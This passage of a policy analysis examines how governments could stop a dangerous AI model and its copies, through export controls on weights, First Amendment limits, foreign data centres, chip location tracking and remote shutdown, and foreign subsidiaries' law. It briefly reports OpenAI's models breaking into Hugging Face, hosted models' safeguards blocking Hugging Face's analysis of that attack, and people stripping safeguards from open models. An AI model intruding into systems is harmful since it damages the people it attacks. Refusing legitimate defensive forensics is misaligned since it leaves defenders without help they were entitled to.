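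The entry was still in the regulations in July 2026, although many accounts had treated the rule as gone since the department's announcement of May 2025. *National Law Review* pointed out in July 2026 that the department had issued only a press release and an instruction not to enforce the rule. Because the text remained, officials could have revived the rule without notice. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, had concluded in May 2026 that the announcement was itself a rule that the department should have submitted to Congress.

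On 19 November 2026, a new rule formally rescinded most of the AI Diffusion Rule and removed entry 4E091, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) also describes the rescission as formal. Both accounts of the entry were therefore right for a time, because it had remained in the regulations for 18 months without being enforced.

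The department can still try sending private letters like the one it sent Anthropic in June. Entry 4E091 was technically available then but would not have helped, because it controlled only the transfer of weights.

### Are weights a form of speech?

An American order against publishing weights would also face a challenge under the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. The main precedents concern encryption. In the 1990s the government treated strong encryption software as a weapon and required a licence to export it, and it counted posting the software on the internet as export. Daniel Bernstein had written an encryption program called Snuffle as an academic project. He sued because the rules stopped him from teaching it, presenting it at conferences or publishing it in journals.

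A federal trial court in California agreed with Bernstein in 1996, and a panel of appeals judges upheld the result in 1999. The panel protected source code, which programmers read and discuss, but not object code. The full appeals court then withdrew the opinion to rehear the case. The government relaxed its encryption rules before the rehearing took place, so *Bernstein* does not bind later courts.

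Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website for a course on computers and the law. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The court added that judges should consider what the code can do when they weigh the government's reasons for regulating it. In the DVD case a year later, the appeals court accepted that code is partly speech but still upheld the order against Corley, because the order was aimed at what the program did.

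*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) applies these cases to AI and concludes that the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms but not weights. Engineers write the algorithms in a readable language and learn similar ones at university. Nobody discusses a trillion weights one by one, and the weights serve as instructions to a machine, so they are more like the object code in *Bernstein*.

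The comparison with object code is good but leaves room for doubt. Some researchers study weights to learn how a model works, and publish altered weights so that others can check their results. A judge might see a professor who does this as closer to Bernstein than to a company releasing a product. Mark and Scher also consider the objection that a language model's functional parts can't be separated from its expressive ones. They think the First Amendment probably protects text that people produce with a model, so a user could claim that losing the model limits her own speech.

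Mark and Scher believe that even if weights are speech, a requirement to obtain approval before release could survive as an administrative prior restraint, meaning a licensing system that delays publication under fixed procedures. American courts accepted such a system for films in the 1960s only if the censor decided quickly and a judge could promptly review the decision. By that standard, an emergency order that expires and gets prompt court review is safer than one with no end date. The FRONTIER Act's limit on early lawsuits would not block constitutional claims, so a developer could bring a free-speech claim at once.

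An order against publishing research would be much harder to defend. Mark and Scher call such an order a classic prior restraint, which courts presume to be unconstitutional unless the publication poses a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. The government might therefore be able to stop Tarn from releasing its weights but not from publishing the methods behind them. A well-funded laboratory in another country could use those methods to train a similar model, although it would still need enough computing capacity.

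This First Amendment protection applies mainly to people under American jurisdiction, who are also the people the government can most easily compel. An American order could not make a university abroad delete its copy of the weights, even though the university cannot count on that protection.

### American and Chinese moves since July 2026

In mid-July the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3, a model that came close to the best American models in several rankings. Moonshot promised to publish the weights on 27 July. A few days before then, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused the company of large-scale distillation of American models. The Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that sanctions and the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that Americans may not supply without a licence, "will be on the table". In *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*,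 Uren (2026) took this as a sign that the administration had decided to act.

Both measures could have made it harder for Moonshot to buy American technology or do business with American firms, and they would have punished past copying if it happened on the scale that Kratsios claimed. Neither could have stopped the company from posting a file. Dean Ball of OpenAI, which would benefit from restrictions on Chinese rivals, doubted that distillation could explain Kimi K3's performance. If he is right, closing Chinese accounts would not have stopped Moonshot from building the model either.

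The administration was more relaxed about open models from American companies. In early August it finished a framework for voluntary testing before release, which covers closed American models with the strongest hacking abilities but exempts American open-weight models (Ramkumar, *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, Wall Street Journal, 2026). The exemption seems backwards if the aim is to find dangerous models while something can still be done about them. Testing before release matters more for open models, because a developer can repair or withdraw a hosted model afterwards but can't recall weights that others have downloaded.

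The exemption makes more sense as industrial policy. *Just Security* reports that Chinese models accounted for 41 per cent of downloads on Hugging Face over the past year, and argues that limits on American open models would push the world towards Chinese ones without slowing China. That is a real drawback, but it concerns who leads the market. A dangerous American model is no easier to recall than a Chinese one.

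In October, China's government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) reports that the draft's thresholds include training with 10²⁶ operations, at least two trillion parameters, and a global top-ten ranking on relevant leaderboards. Foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites, apps and APIs. The proposal was open for public comment until 15 November.

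The Chinese draft would restrict transfers of the weights but not hosted use. By contrast, the United States cut foreigners off from a hosted model in June and has since dropped its export-control entry for weights. China's approach would make later emergency orders more effective, because China could cut off foreigners' access to a model they can reach only through Chinese servers. Foreign customers may see that as a reason to avoid such models.

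The leaderboard test could cause problems. A developer has to know before publication whether it needs a licence, but a new model may not have a ranking yet. Moonshot happened to offer Kimi K3 as a hosted service first, which gave evaluators time to rank it. A model may also drop out of the top ten a few months later as better ones appear. If the other thresholds did not apply to it, its developer could then publish the weights, so the control would only have delayed publication.

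### What an order buys when similar models circulate

How long a delay lasts depends on how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, puts the average lag at about four months. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found a lag of four to seven months depending on the measure, Uren reported in July. The institute compared Chinese models from mid-April with the latest American ones. Kimi K3 came out after those models, so the gap may have narrowed since. *National Law Review* cites estimates from US government evaluators, who put one DeepSeek model about eight months behind in May and another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, about six months behind in July.

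If a government stops a hosted model on the day of its release, before anyone has copied it, people elsewhere will probably be able to download something similar within four to eight months. If the government acts three months after the release, it gains one to five months of delay. If it orders a company to withdraw an open-weight model, it may gain almost nothing, since other open models of similar ability are usually available.

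These lags are averages over many tests, but an order normally responds to one danger. For the hacking task behind the June order, Anthropic's tests of Kimi K2.7 suggested no lag, even if Fable 5 was months ahead in other ways. A government should test available open models for the specific dangerous ability before it estimates how much time an order would gain.

In *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, Mozilla's chief technology officer, Krikorian, accepts that an export control "can buy friction and time" but argues that this is different from safety. He says lasting protection comes from fixing the software attackers would target, and that the June order took the best tool for this away from many defenders. Mozilla had used an earlier Mythos model to fix 271 bugs in a single release of its Firefox browser.

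Other figures in the same article show why the delay could still matter. By late May, Anthropic had disclosed 1,596 bugs in 281 open-source projects, whose maintainers had patched 97 of them, about 6 per cent. Krikorian notes that most of the bugs are not working exploits. But if maintainers need many months to deal with the unpatched bugs, an extra four months before attackers get a similar model would help. That benefit is lost if the order also stops maintainers from using the restricted model. The June exemption for trusted partners partly addressed this problem.

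A delay helps less against other dangers. A software company can send a fix to millions of computers in a day, but developing and distributing a vaccine usually takes far longer than the lag. An order against a model that helps people make a biological weapon might postpone an attack without leaving society much better prepared for it. The delay would still have some value, especially if police could use it to find the people planning the attack.

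A stolen or downloaded copy also loses value after an order because its holder gets no new versions from the developer. If open models catch up in four to eight months, a copy of today's best model soon gives its holder no advantage over anyone with an internet connection. This is a serious problem for a company that wanted to compete with the original, but less of one for a criminal who only needs a model good enough to break into a particular hospital. Until the hospital repairs its systems, the old copy is as dangerous to it as before.

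Blocking updates can also do harm. If Tarn discovers that its model gives dangerous advice on medicines while an order bars it from sending out new versions, the university in B is left with the faulty one. An order could avoid this by letting the developer keep sending safety fixes, at least to holders it knows and trusts.

A copy's independence makes it hard to stop, but can also be useful in an emergency. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading hosted models, but their safeguards blocked the work because the evidence contained real attack commands. Hugging Face then used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it could run on its own hardware, and worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. Uren, who describes the episode, also expects people to remove the safeguards from increasingly capable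 open models and misuse them.

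## Computing capacity in other countries

Someone who holds a copy of a model's weights still needs computers to run it. A government that can't compel the holder may try to stop the computers instead, but many of those are abroad too. Its power over them depends on which country they are in, who operates them and who supplies the chips.

### Who controls a data centre

*AI Compute Sovereignty*, by Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, treats these as three separate levels of control over compute. It covers nine public cloud providers, companies that rent out computers over the internet, which together held about 70 per cent of the world market. According to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*, the nine had 225 cloud regions, or clusters of large connected data centres. The 132 regions with AI chips were in just 33 countries, 24 of which had infrastructure for training. Most governments therefore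 have no such region on their own soil to inspect or close.

The state where a data centre is located can send in the police or cut the electricity. The operator can log in from anywhere and stop the machines. A chip supplier can usually do neither, but it can withhold further deliveries, repairs and software updates. An Amazon data centre in Frankfurt that uses Nvidia chips is on German territory, but its operator and chip supplier are American.

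A map of computing capacity that shows only buildings, operators and chips would leave out the customers using them. According to NDTV's *How AI Is Rewriting The Global Technology Order*, which cites the Wall Street Journal, the Chinese company ByteDance was using 36,000 advanced chips in Malaysia through a cloud partner.

The United States is strong on all three levels. It has received 72 per cent of the world's AI compute since 2022, and China about 10 per cent, including the chips China makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The American share of new compute was 60 to 63 per cent from 2022 to 2024, about 72 per cent in 2025 and 78 per cent in the first half of 2026, according to the yearly figures behind that average, relayed by an investor newsletter, Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft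 and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Some of this compute is in their data centres abroad.

An American order can therefore stop most of the world's very large training runs without help from other governments. It is much less effective against small users. Tarn's trillion-weight model fits on a server with eight chips, and even the few per cent of world compute in smaller countries amounts to a great many such servers.

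Suppose Tarn is an American company, the weights of its model have leaked, and three foreign companies now sell access to the model. The first rents servers in Frankfurt from an American cloud company. The second rents from a Malaysian operator in Johor that owns Nvidia chips. The third rents from Huawei in Inner Mongolia. The US government wants to stop all three copies.

### An American operator in Frankfurt

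The cloud company is headquartered in the United States, so the US government can compel it to suspend the customer's account. An engineer in Seattle can do this within minutes, and the servers in Frankfurt then stop running the model.

Finding the account takes longer. A cloud company knows who pays for a server but doesn't normally look at what the customer runs on it. If the customer offers the model as a public service, investigators can trace its internet address to the provider, who can match it to an account, perhaps the same day. If the customer uses the model privately, the provider may have to search a very large number of accounts for a file that the customer has renamed or encrypted. The customer can also copy the weights elsewhere before anybody finds the account, and open another with a rival provider.

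A sanction deals with the last problem better than an order to a single provider, because it forbids every American company to serve the person it names. It can also affect that person's institution. In the International Criminal Court email case described earlier, the United States sanctioned only the prosecutor, Karim Khan, over the court's arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu. But Microsoft's customer was the court, so Microsoft's legal duty put commercial pressure on the whole institution.

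Microsoft first said that the cutoff was the court's own choice, but withdrew that statement after the reports of its warning, which Chavez recounts. If those reports are right, a provider can carry out a sanction by making its customer cut off an account instead of doing so itself. The case is weaker evidence about AI models, because Khan had an account in his own name, whereas the people running Tarn's leaked model may hide behind a company that isn't on any sanctions list.

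If the model is also attacking German hospitals, the two governments' interests coincide, and German police can order the operator to stop. If Germany objects, it can support a legal challenge by the customer or order the provider's local company to keep the service running, which would subject that company to conflicting demands from the two governments. Taking over the building might not help, because the software that assigns work to the servers may depend on systems in the United States.

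Over a longer period, a host state can change who operates the machines on its territory. The proposed European Cloud and AI Development Act would sort services into four levels, and the higher levels would have stricter requirements for European ownership and location. Tech Policy Press describes the act's aim as keeping non-European providers out of sensitive work. American companies have responded with separately governed European clouds and other products. Google sells a cloud product that customers can disconnect from outside networks, so an engineer in the United States could not log in to stop it. Microsoft has promised to challenge any order that would suspend its European operations.

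Stanford's HAI institute surveyed such products and found that they give customers more control over computing but often only change how those customers depend on American suppliers. This seems true of the disconnected cloud, since an American order can't shut it down quickly but can still stop Google from supplying the next version of the software.

### A Malaysian operator with American chips

The operator in Johor has no American parent, and its own staff run the machines. The United States can forbid Nvidia to sell it chips or provide support, and can use the foreign direct product rule to stop deliveries of chips made abroad with American technology. It can also sanction the operator, cutting it off from American banks and suppliers, but none of these measures turns off chips that already work.

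They act at very different speeds. Losing software support may matter within weeks if a fault appears, or not for years if the operator leaves a working system alone. Broken parts also accumulate slowly. If 5 per cent of the operator's chips fail permanently each year (an illustrative figure) and it can't replace any, it still has about 90 per cent of them after two years.

Cutting off an operator's supply of new chips would harm its business before it stopped the model from running. The compute in the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. If the world's installed compute grows at the same rate, an operator that has 1 per cent of it and receives no new chips will have 0.4 per cent after one year and 0.16 per cent after two. An operator that wants to stay in business therefore has a strong reason to close one customer's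 account rather than lose its supply, and may do so within days of a credible threat. An operator built mainly to serve that customer has less to lose by refusing.

The US government has avoided ordering foreign data centres to stop using chips they already hold. On 31 May 2026 the Commerce Department's export-control bureau confirmed that companies based in China and certain other countries need a licence for advanced chips wherever in the world they take delivery. Under the same guidance (BIS, 2026), genuine data-centre operators need not stop what they are already doing. The law firm Hogan Lovells explains that this covers using and servicing even chips that arrived without a valid licence, until the bureau gives further notice. If the bureau tolerated unlicensed chips to avoid disrupting data centres, it would struggle to present a shutdown of lawfully bought ones as routine.

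The United States has softened cutoffs of other products too. It let American users of software from Kaspersky, a Russian security company, receive updates for a time after a ban, and it licensed suppliers to keep Huawei's existing networks running. In both cases, an abrupt cutoff would have harmed people who merely used the product.

Malaysia's government can make the operator's choice easier or harder. Its police could shut down the servers in an hour, far sooner than any American supply measure would take effect. The government could also forbid the operator to obey a foreign government, or help the operator find other suppliers. Chinese chips are the obvious alternative, but they are scarce. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026.

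The US government may not know who such an operator serves. C4ADS (2026), a research group that traces illicit networks, describes Megaspeed, a Singapore company that imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2022 and 2025. Bloomberg and the New York Times called it the largest importer of Nvidia hardware in Southeast Asia, and its ultimate owners may have ties to China. Epoch AI also found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. This gap is consistent with smuggling.

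### A Chinese operator with Chinese chips

Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, China, uses Huawei's own Ascend chips. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts its compute at 81,000 H100-equivalents, a unit based on Nvidia's H100 chip. That is 7 per cent of the compute at Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre. But by the rough calculation in the discussion of copies, a service needs about 80,000 chips for a million simultaneous users, so this site alone could run Tarn's model on that scale.

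The United States can't give Huawei orders or close the accounts of Huawei's customers. It also has little left to withhold, because Huawei is already under heavy restrictions. It can only slow the supply of new chips. Advanced AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which is fast memory stacked close to the processor, and Chinese factories still make little of it. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026 and 11 times as much in 2028. Without foreign memory, Huawei's output could fall to around 1 per cent of Nvidia's by 2028.

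Such a shortage limits how far China can expand, which matters for an order against training, but it doesn't stop a model at Horinger this year. Smuggled American chips are no easier to stop, because their buyers never had an official support contract that Nvidia could end. Epoch AI's median estimate is that the equivalent of 660,000 H100s had reached China illegally by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total compute. The estimate ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

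An American order has no effect at Horinger, so the Chinese government doesn't need to respond to it. It could still retaliate if the United States tightened controls on memory or equipment. Only the Chinese government could stop this copy quickly, and it might agree to do so if the model endangered China as well.

The times in the table are rough judgements and assume that investigators have already found the copy.

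| Copy | What the United States can do | Time to stop the model | Host state's options |
|---|---|---|---|
| American operator, Frankfurt | Order the operator to close the account; sanction the customer | Minutes to hours | Order the local company to continue; move sensitive work to European operators |
| Malaysian operator, Johor | Threaten or cut off chips, support and banking | Days if the operator gives in; years if it refuses | Close the site itself; forbid compliance; seek other suppliers |
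| Huawei, Horinger | Restrict memory and chipmaking tools | No direct means | Ignore the order; retaliate; stop the model for its own reasons |

### Making remote use a controlled act

American export controls long covered chip sales much better than chip rentals. As recently as April 2026, Epoch AI noted that Chinese customers who were not on a sanctions list could generally use advanced chips outside China, as long as they didn't use them for a forbidden purpose. ByteDance could therefore rent chips in Malaysia that it couldn't import.

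U.S. Congress' *Remote Access Security Act* would close this gap in the Export Control Reform Act, which now covers exports, re-exports and transfers. The bill would add remote access, meaning that a foreign person uses an item under American jurisdiction over a network from a different location. The Secretary of Commerce would first have to determine that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy.

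The definition refers to an "item", which includes software and technology as well as chips, so on a plain reading it could cover a foreigner who uses a hosted model. The order against Fable 5 in June had a doubtful legal basis because remote use didn't clearly count as an export. This bill would largely remove that doubt, although its supporters have talked mainly about chips.

The definition of remote access doesn't cover a Malaysian engineer working beside the servers in Johor, so her company could run Tarn's model on site for itself. The definition does apply once a customer in Jakarta logs in, if the chips are under American jurisdiction. The Secretary could then require a licence, and anyone who provided the access without one would break American law, though the US government would still need some way to penalise a Malaysian company for doing so.

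The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026 (The Lobby News, *Remote Access Security Act*). It has been with the Senate Banking Committee since, along with a Senate version that Dave McCormick, a Pennsylvania Republican, introduced in December 2025 (WTFVote, *Remote Access Security Act*). Neither is likely to pass on its own before the present Congress ends, but some of their content may pass as part of another bill. On 4 December 2026 Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that congressional leaders had agreed to put the AI Overwatch Act into the yearly defence bill. It includes language, backed by McCormick, to keep Chinese AI companies from using advanced chips in foreign data centres. That language is narrower than the House bill and would not apply to a German company that runs a leaked model.

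The Commerce Department has meanwhile acted under its existing powers. Its interim rule of November 2026, which also removed the export entry for model weights, requires a licence to send chips to foreign data centres that supply large amounts of compute to companies based in China and 21 other places. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) says that data centres already doing this have 90 days to get a licence. The rule is in force from 19 November, so that period ends on 17 February 2027. The rule also requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, with an exception for some American-owned buyers.

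The threshold is an aggregate total processing performance of 12 million. This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so it scores about 15,800, and about 760 of them reach the threshold. At 40 per cent of full speed, they would need more than ten years to perform the 10²⁶ operations at which the FRONTIER Act begins to apply. The rule therefore suits an effort to stop foreign training of leading models. But 760 chips fill 95 servers, and a copy of Tarn's model needs only one server, so a data centre could rent out dozens of copies without reaching the threshold.

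### Checking the customer

A rule about remote use only works if the operator knows who its users are. Know-your-customer rules have long required banks to verify their customers' identity and report suspicious transactions. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that without similar rules for cloud companies, the US government can't know how China is using foreign compute or how companies are avoiding existing rules.

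The United States has begun to require such checks as a condition of buying chips. Under a January 2026 rule published in the Federal Register, companies that receive certain licensed chips in China must screen their customers to prevent remote access by forbidden parties. According to PolicyRisk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached*, exporters must also give the department lists of the remote users they expect from China, Russia, Iran and five other places, including companies whose ultimate parent is based in one of those places. In an emergency, officials could start with the users on these lists.

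The Cloud Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced in June 2026, would let American cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse of their services to the Commerce Department. IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026) quotes Gottheimer as saying that the bill gives companies the legal clarity they need to report. This would help providers that worry about breaching customer confidentiality, but because reporting is voluntary, a provider could still stay silent to keep a customer.

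Identity checks catch careless users more easily than determined ones. A Chinese laboratory can rent through a company in Singapore with valid documents, and someone who stole Tarn's weights can pay another person to open an account. Even if a provider knows who the customer is, it would have to inspect the customer's files or programs to learn whether they are running a forbidden model, and a hospital with patient records has good reason to refuse. A reasonable compromise is to verify the identity of everyone who rents a lot of compute and to inspect a workload only when there is specific evidence.

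### Chips that report where they are

The Chip Security Act, also set to be included in the defence bill, would direct the Commerce Department to require a location-tracking or inventory mechanism for advanced AI chips sent abroad. Nvidia and other members of an industry group had objected that tracking was untested and might not be feasible. On 30 November 2026, three days before its chief executive appeared at a Senate hearing, Nvidia said it would require foreign neoclouds, companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, to use such a tool (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*).

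The operator installs the tool, a program called Fleet Intelligence, on its servers. It reads data about the chips and sends it to a cloud service run by Nvidia. According to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), it works with the three latest generations of Nvidia's data-centre chips. The two newest also support cryptographic checks that the chips are genuine and that nobody has altered their configuration.

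EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the location estimate relies partly on how long messages take to travel. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a server in Kuala Lumpur sends a message to a chip and receives the reply 2 milliseconds later, the signal has travelled at most 400 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 200 kilometres. A reply from a chip in southern China, some 2,500 kilometres away, would take at least about 25 milliseconds. An operator can delay a reply to make a chip seem further away, but can't speed up the signal to make it seem closer.

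It could cheat by putting a machine in Kuala Lumpur that answers in the chip's place. The cryptographic proof is meant to prevent this, because only the real chip should hold the secret key needed for a valid answer. Someone who extracted that key could defeat the check.

The location-verification method is accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to a figure from the Georgetown research centre CSET cited in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is accurate enough to distinguish Malaysia from China, but not to reliably distinguish Singapore from Johor, the Malaysian state across a narrow strait. This would matter if only one of the two governments had agreed to an order.

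Nvidia says the tool already covers more than 100,000 chips, so it works at scale in ordinary use. But the owners of most of those chips chose to install it, and nobody has published figures on how often it detects an owner who is trying to hide something. Nvidia has not said when the new requirement begins or how an audit will verify a location. A smuggler can leave the program off. Nvidia may infer from the missing report that something is wrong, but the chip keeps working.

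Foreign operators also object to having to send information about their equipment to an American company so that the American government can audit it. If that government later wanted to issue an emergency order against foreign compute, it could use the same records to help decide which operators to threaten. A legitimate operator may accept this to get its next delivery, but its own government may see it as surveillance of national infrastructure.

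### Chips that someone else can switch off

Nvidia cannot stop a chip just by reading its data. Designers would have to build a control into the chip or the basic software it needs to start. In one proposed design, a chip runs only while it holds a valid digital licence, which its maker renews at intervals. The maker could then stop a chip in Johor by not renewing its licence, without anyone having to find the machine.

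How quickly the chips would stop depends on how long each licence lasts. With 30-day licences renewed on different dates, chips would run for an average of 15 more days after the maker stopped renewing them, and some would run for the full 30. One-day licences would suit an emergency much better, but a network fault or an attack on the maker's licensing service could then stop every licensed chip in the world within a day, including those in hospitals.

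Such a control also stops everything running on the chip, even though the government may object to only one model. If the operator in Johor uses the same servers for Tarn's model and a bank's fraud checks, both stop. The cloud provider in Frankfurt can close a single account, so its control is more precise as well as faster.

Nvidia opposes building back doors or kill switches into chips. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned the company over alleged security risks in its H20 chip, after members of Congress had called for tracking features. Nvidia answered that its chips have neither, and that adding them would give hackers and hostile governments a weakness to exploit. Nvidia has a commercial interest in this position, because foreign customers will hesitate to buy a chip that the US government can disable. But the security argument is still good, because anyone who stole the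 licensing key could disable chips or keep stolen ones running.

A remote switch also gives the issuing state a power that other countries will try to escape. The United States faced a milder version of this problem with GPS. It deliberately degraded the civilian signal until 2000, and in 2007 it committed to building future satellites without the ability to do so. Other countries have more reason to trust equipment without a switch than a promise not to use one. If chipmakers did add a switch, Malaysia might reasonably demand that it stop a chip only when both governments agree.

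So far, there is much stronger evidence that location reporting works than that remote shutdown does. Thousands of operators' machines already send location data in ordinary use, but no chipmaker has publicly shown that it can safely disable a large foreign data centre against the owner's wishes.

### Terms agreed with the United Arab Emirates

A host state can also consent. In 2024 Microsoft and G42, an Emirati AI company, agreed on rules for their joint work. The US and Emirati governments later made their own arrangement, the US–UAE AI Acceleration Partnership, which includes security standards, audits and joint oversight. If the Emirates keep to the security terms, they get continued access to American chips. According to Chavez, officials called that promise "ironclad" after the partnership's first working-group meeting in spring 2026.

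The United States has no right to send inspectors into a data centre in Abu Dhabi on its own authority, but it may lawfully do so if the Emirates consent to let auditors in. The audits also give Washington information that it lacks about Megaspeed's chips. The Emirates have reason to keep cooperating because they want the next delivery.

However, the terms mostly protect American technology from diversion to others, and don't give Washington a general right to stop a model that the Emirates are using as agreed. Suppose Tarn's leaked model turns up in Abu Dhabi. If the partnership's rules forbid stolen weights, the United States can complain of a breach and withhold chips. If the Emirates instead have a properly licensed copy and Tarn's government changes its mind about the danger, the promise of continued supply works against the order.

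Chavez proposes building on this arrangement for other trusted partners. The United States would state the grounds on which it may cut them off, normally give notice and time to fix the problem, and keep a faster procedure for narrowly defined emergencies. Health care and other essential public services would stay connected even then. Such terms would give a host state a reason to prepare for an emergency stop, because it would know in advance what it might lose. At first, however, the terms would be one administration's promise. Chavez points out that unless Congress writes such a promise into law, a later president can withdraw it overnight while keeping the powers it was meant to restrain.

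## Subsidiaries under another state's law

A foreign data centre often belongs to a local company that the developer owns. If Tarn's subsidiary in country B holds a copy of the weights and runs the model there, the government of A can order Tarn to make the subsidiary stop. But Tarn's power over the subsidiary comes from B's company law, and B's courts can limit or suspend that power.

### A company with its own directors

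Tarn, a hypothetical parent company, has a foreign subsidiary called Tarn Services, which signs its own contracts, employs its own staff and rents its own servers. If Tarn Services cuts off service to a hospital in breach of contract, the hospital normally has to sue Tarn Services rather than Tarn. Lawyers call this separate legal personality. It protects the parent from the subsidiary's debts, but it also means the parent can't treat the subsidiary's staff and machines as its own.

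As the owner, Tarn can normally appoint and dismiss the subsidiary's directors. The directors run the company, and countries differ on whose interests they must serve. In Delaware, where many American companies are registered, the directors of a solvent, wholly owned subsidiary manage it in the parent's interest. Dutch directors must serve the company itself and its business, and may refuse an owner's instruction that would harm either.

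In Germany, whether a parent can command its subsidiary depends on the type of company. Shareholders can give binding instructions to the managers of a GmbH, the usual form for a private company, as long as the instructions are lawful. The management board of an AG, a form that many large companies use, runs the business on its own responsibility unless the parent has signed a control agreement with it. So Tarn's power to command its subsidiary in an emergency may depend on how its lawyers set up the subsidiary years ago, perhaps for tax reasons.

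### From the order to the machines

Suppose A orders Tarn at noon to stop every copy of its model. For the servers in B to stop, four things have to happen:

1. The government must write an order that covers the subsidiary. An order about Tarn's "own operations" may not, and the AI Kill Switch Act doesn't expressly bind a parent's affiliates. American sanctions on Iran show how to close this gap, because they penalise a parent company for what its foreign subsidiaries do.
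2. Tarn must instruct the directors of Tarn Services or replace them. A sole owner can often do this in a day. If a bank in B owns 20 per cent of the shares, Tarn may have to call a meeting first, which takes at least a week's notice in a German GmbH.
3. The directors must decide to obey. They will ask whether stopping the service breaks B's law, how much the company will owe its customers, and whether they could be personally liable.
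4. The engineers must shut the servers down. They work for Tarn Services, so they may refuse an instruction that comes straight from Tarn. Some may also lack the passwords they need.

If Tarn's own staff in A can log in to the servers, Tarn may not need the directors or the local engineers. But the directors can withdraw Tarn's permission to log in. Logging in after that could count as a computer crime in B, and a careful board would also change the passwords.

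Suppose that at two o'clock B's health minister orders Tarn Services to keep the model running for the country's hospitals. B can fine or prosecute the directors if they obey Tarn instead. If they obey the minister, Tarn can dismiss them, and they may also risk arrest on their next trip to A. The FRONTIER Act, for example, would bind a developer's affiliates and send wilful violators to prison, though directors who live in B will usually be more afraid of arrest at home.

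### Two courts that overruled an American owner

In the winter of 1964–65 a French truck maker, Berliet, ordered trailers from Fruehauf-France, a French company with a majority of American shareholders. Quimbee's *Fruehauf Corp. v. Massardy*, a brief for law students, records that Berliet meant to export the trailers to China. The United States then banned trade with China, and the Treasury told the American parent in Detroit to have the contract stopped. Berliet refused to release Fruehauf-France from the contract and threatened to claim damages of more than five million francs.

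The American directors had a majority on the board and would have cancelled the contract. The French directors, led by the company's president, Massardy, went to court. A commercial court appointed an administrator to run Fruehauf-France for three months and carry out the contract, and in May 1965 the Paris Court of Appeal upheld the appointment. The judges put the company's interests above its majority shareholders' wishes because breaking the contract would have ruined the company's finances and put more than 600 people out of work. Fruehauf-France delivered the trailers. The Treasury took no further action, reasoning that the American parent no longer controlled the company.

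Given the Treasury's reaction, a parent that privately opposes an order might not fight very hard to stop a foreign court from appointing an administrator over its subsidiary. If a court in B appoints one over Tarn Services, Tarn can tell A that it is no longer able to comply.

The second case came out of the Soviet gas pipeline dispute of 1982. That June, the United States extended its embargo on pipeline equipment to the foreign subsidiaries of American companies. Sensor Nederland, a Dutch company with a Texan parent, had agreed to sell a French buyer 2,400 strings of geophones, which detect vibrations in the ground, for delivery to the Soviet Union. According to Quimbee's *Compagnie Europeenne des Petroles S.A. v. Sensor Nederland B.V*, Sensor said it had to respect the embargo because it was an American company's subsidiary. The buyer sued in The Hague.

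The court ruled for the buyer on 17 September 1982 and ordered Sensor to deliver. It considered the grounds on which international law might have let the United States make such a rule, which the headnote of *Compagnie Européenne des Pétroles SA v. Sensor Nederland BV* (2021) lists as nationality, protection of the state and effects. The court treated Sensor as Dutch because it was formed under Dutch law, the same test that a 1956 treaty between the two countries applied to companies in general. It found that the embargo served American foreign policy more than the security of the state, and that a Dutch company's sale of geophones to a French one had no direct effect in the United States. President Reagan lifted the embargo in November.

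Both judgments involved orders that served a foreign policy the host state didn't share. France sold goods to China, and the Netherlands wanted the pipeline. An order against a model that is breaking into hospitals in A would be much easier to justify on the effects ground than the geophone embargo was. The Paris reasoning could even support such an order, because a company that keeps running a harmful model may face ruinous lawsuits. But if A only fears what the model might do, a court in B could see the order as another embargo.

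### Nexperia and its Chinese factories

Nexperia, a Dutch company based in Nijmegen, makes simple chips for cars and household electronics. It belongs to a Chinese company, Wingtech, and owns several companies in China. The Dutch authorities have therefore dealt with it both as the host state of a Chinese-owned subsidiary and as the home state of a company with Chinese subsidiaries. They have had much more success as the host state.

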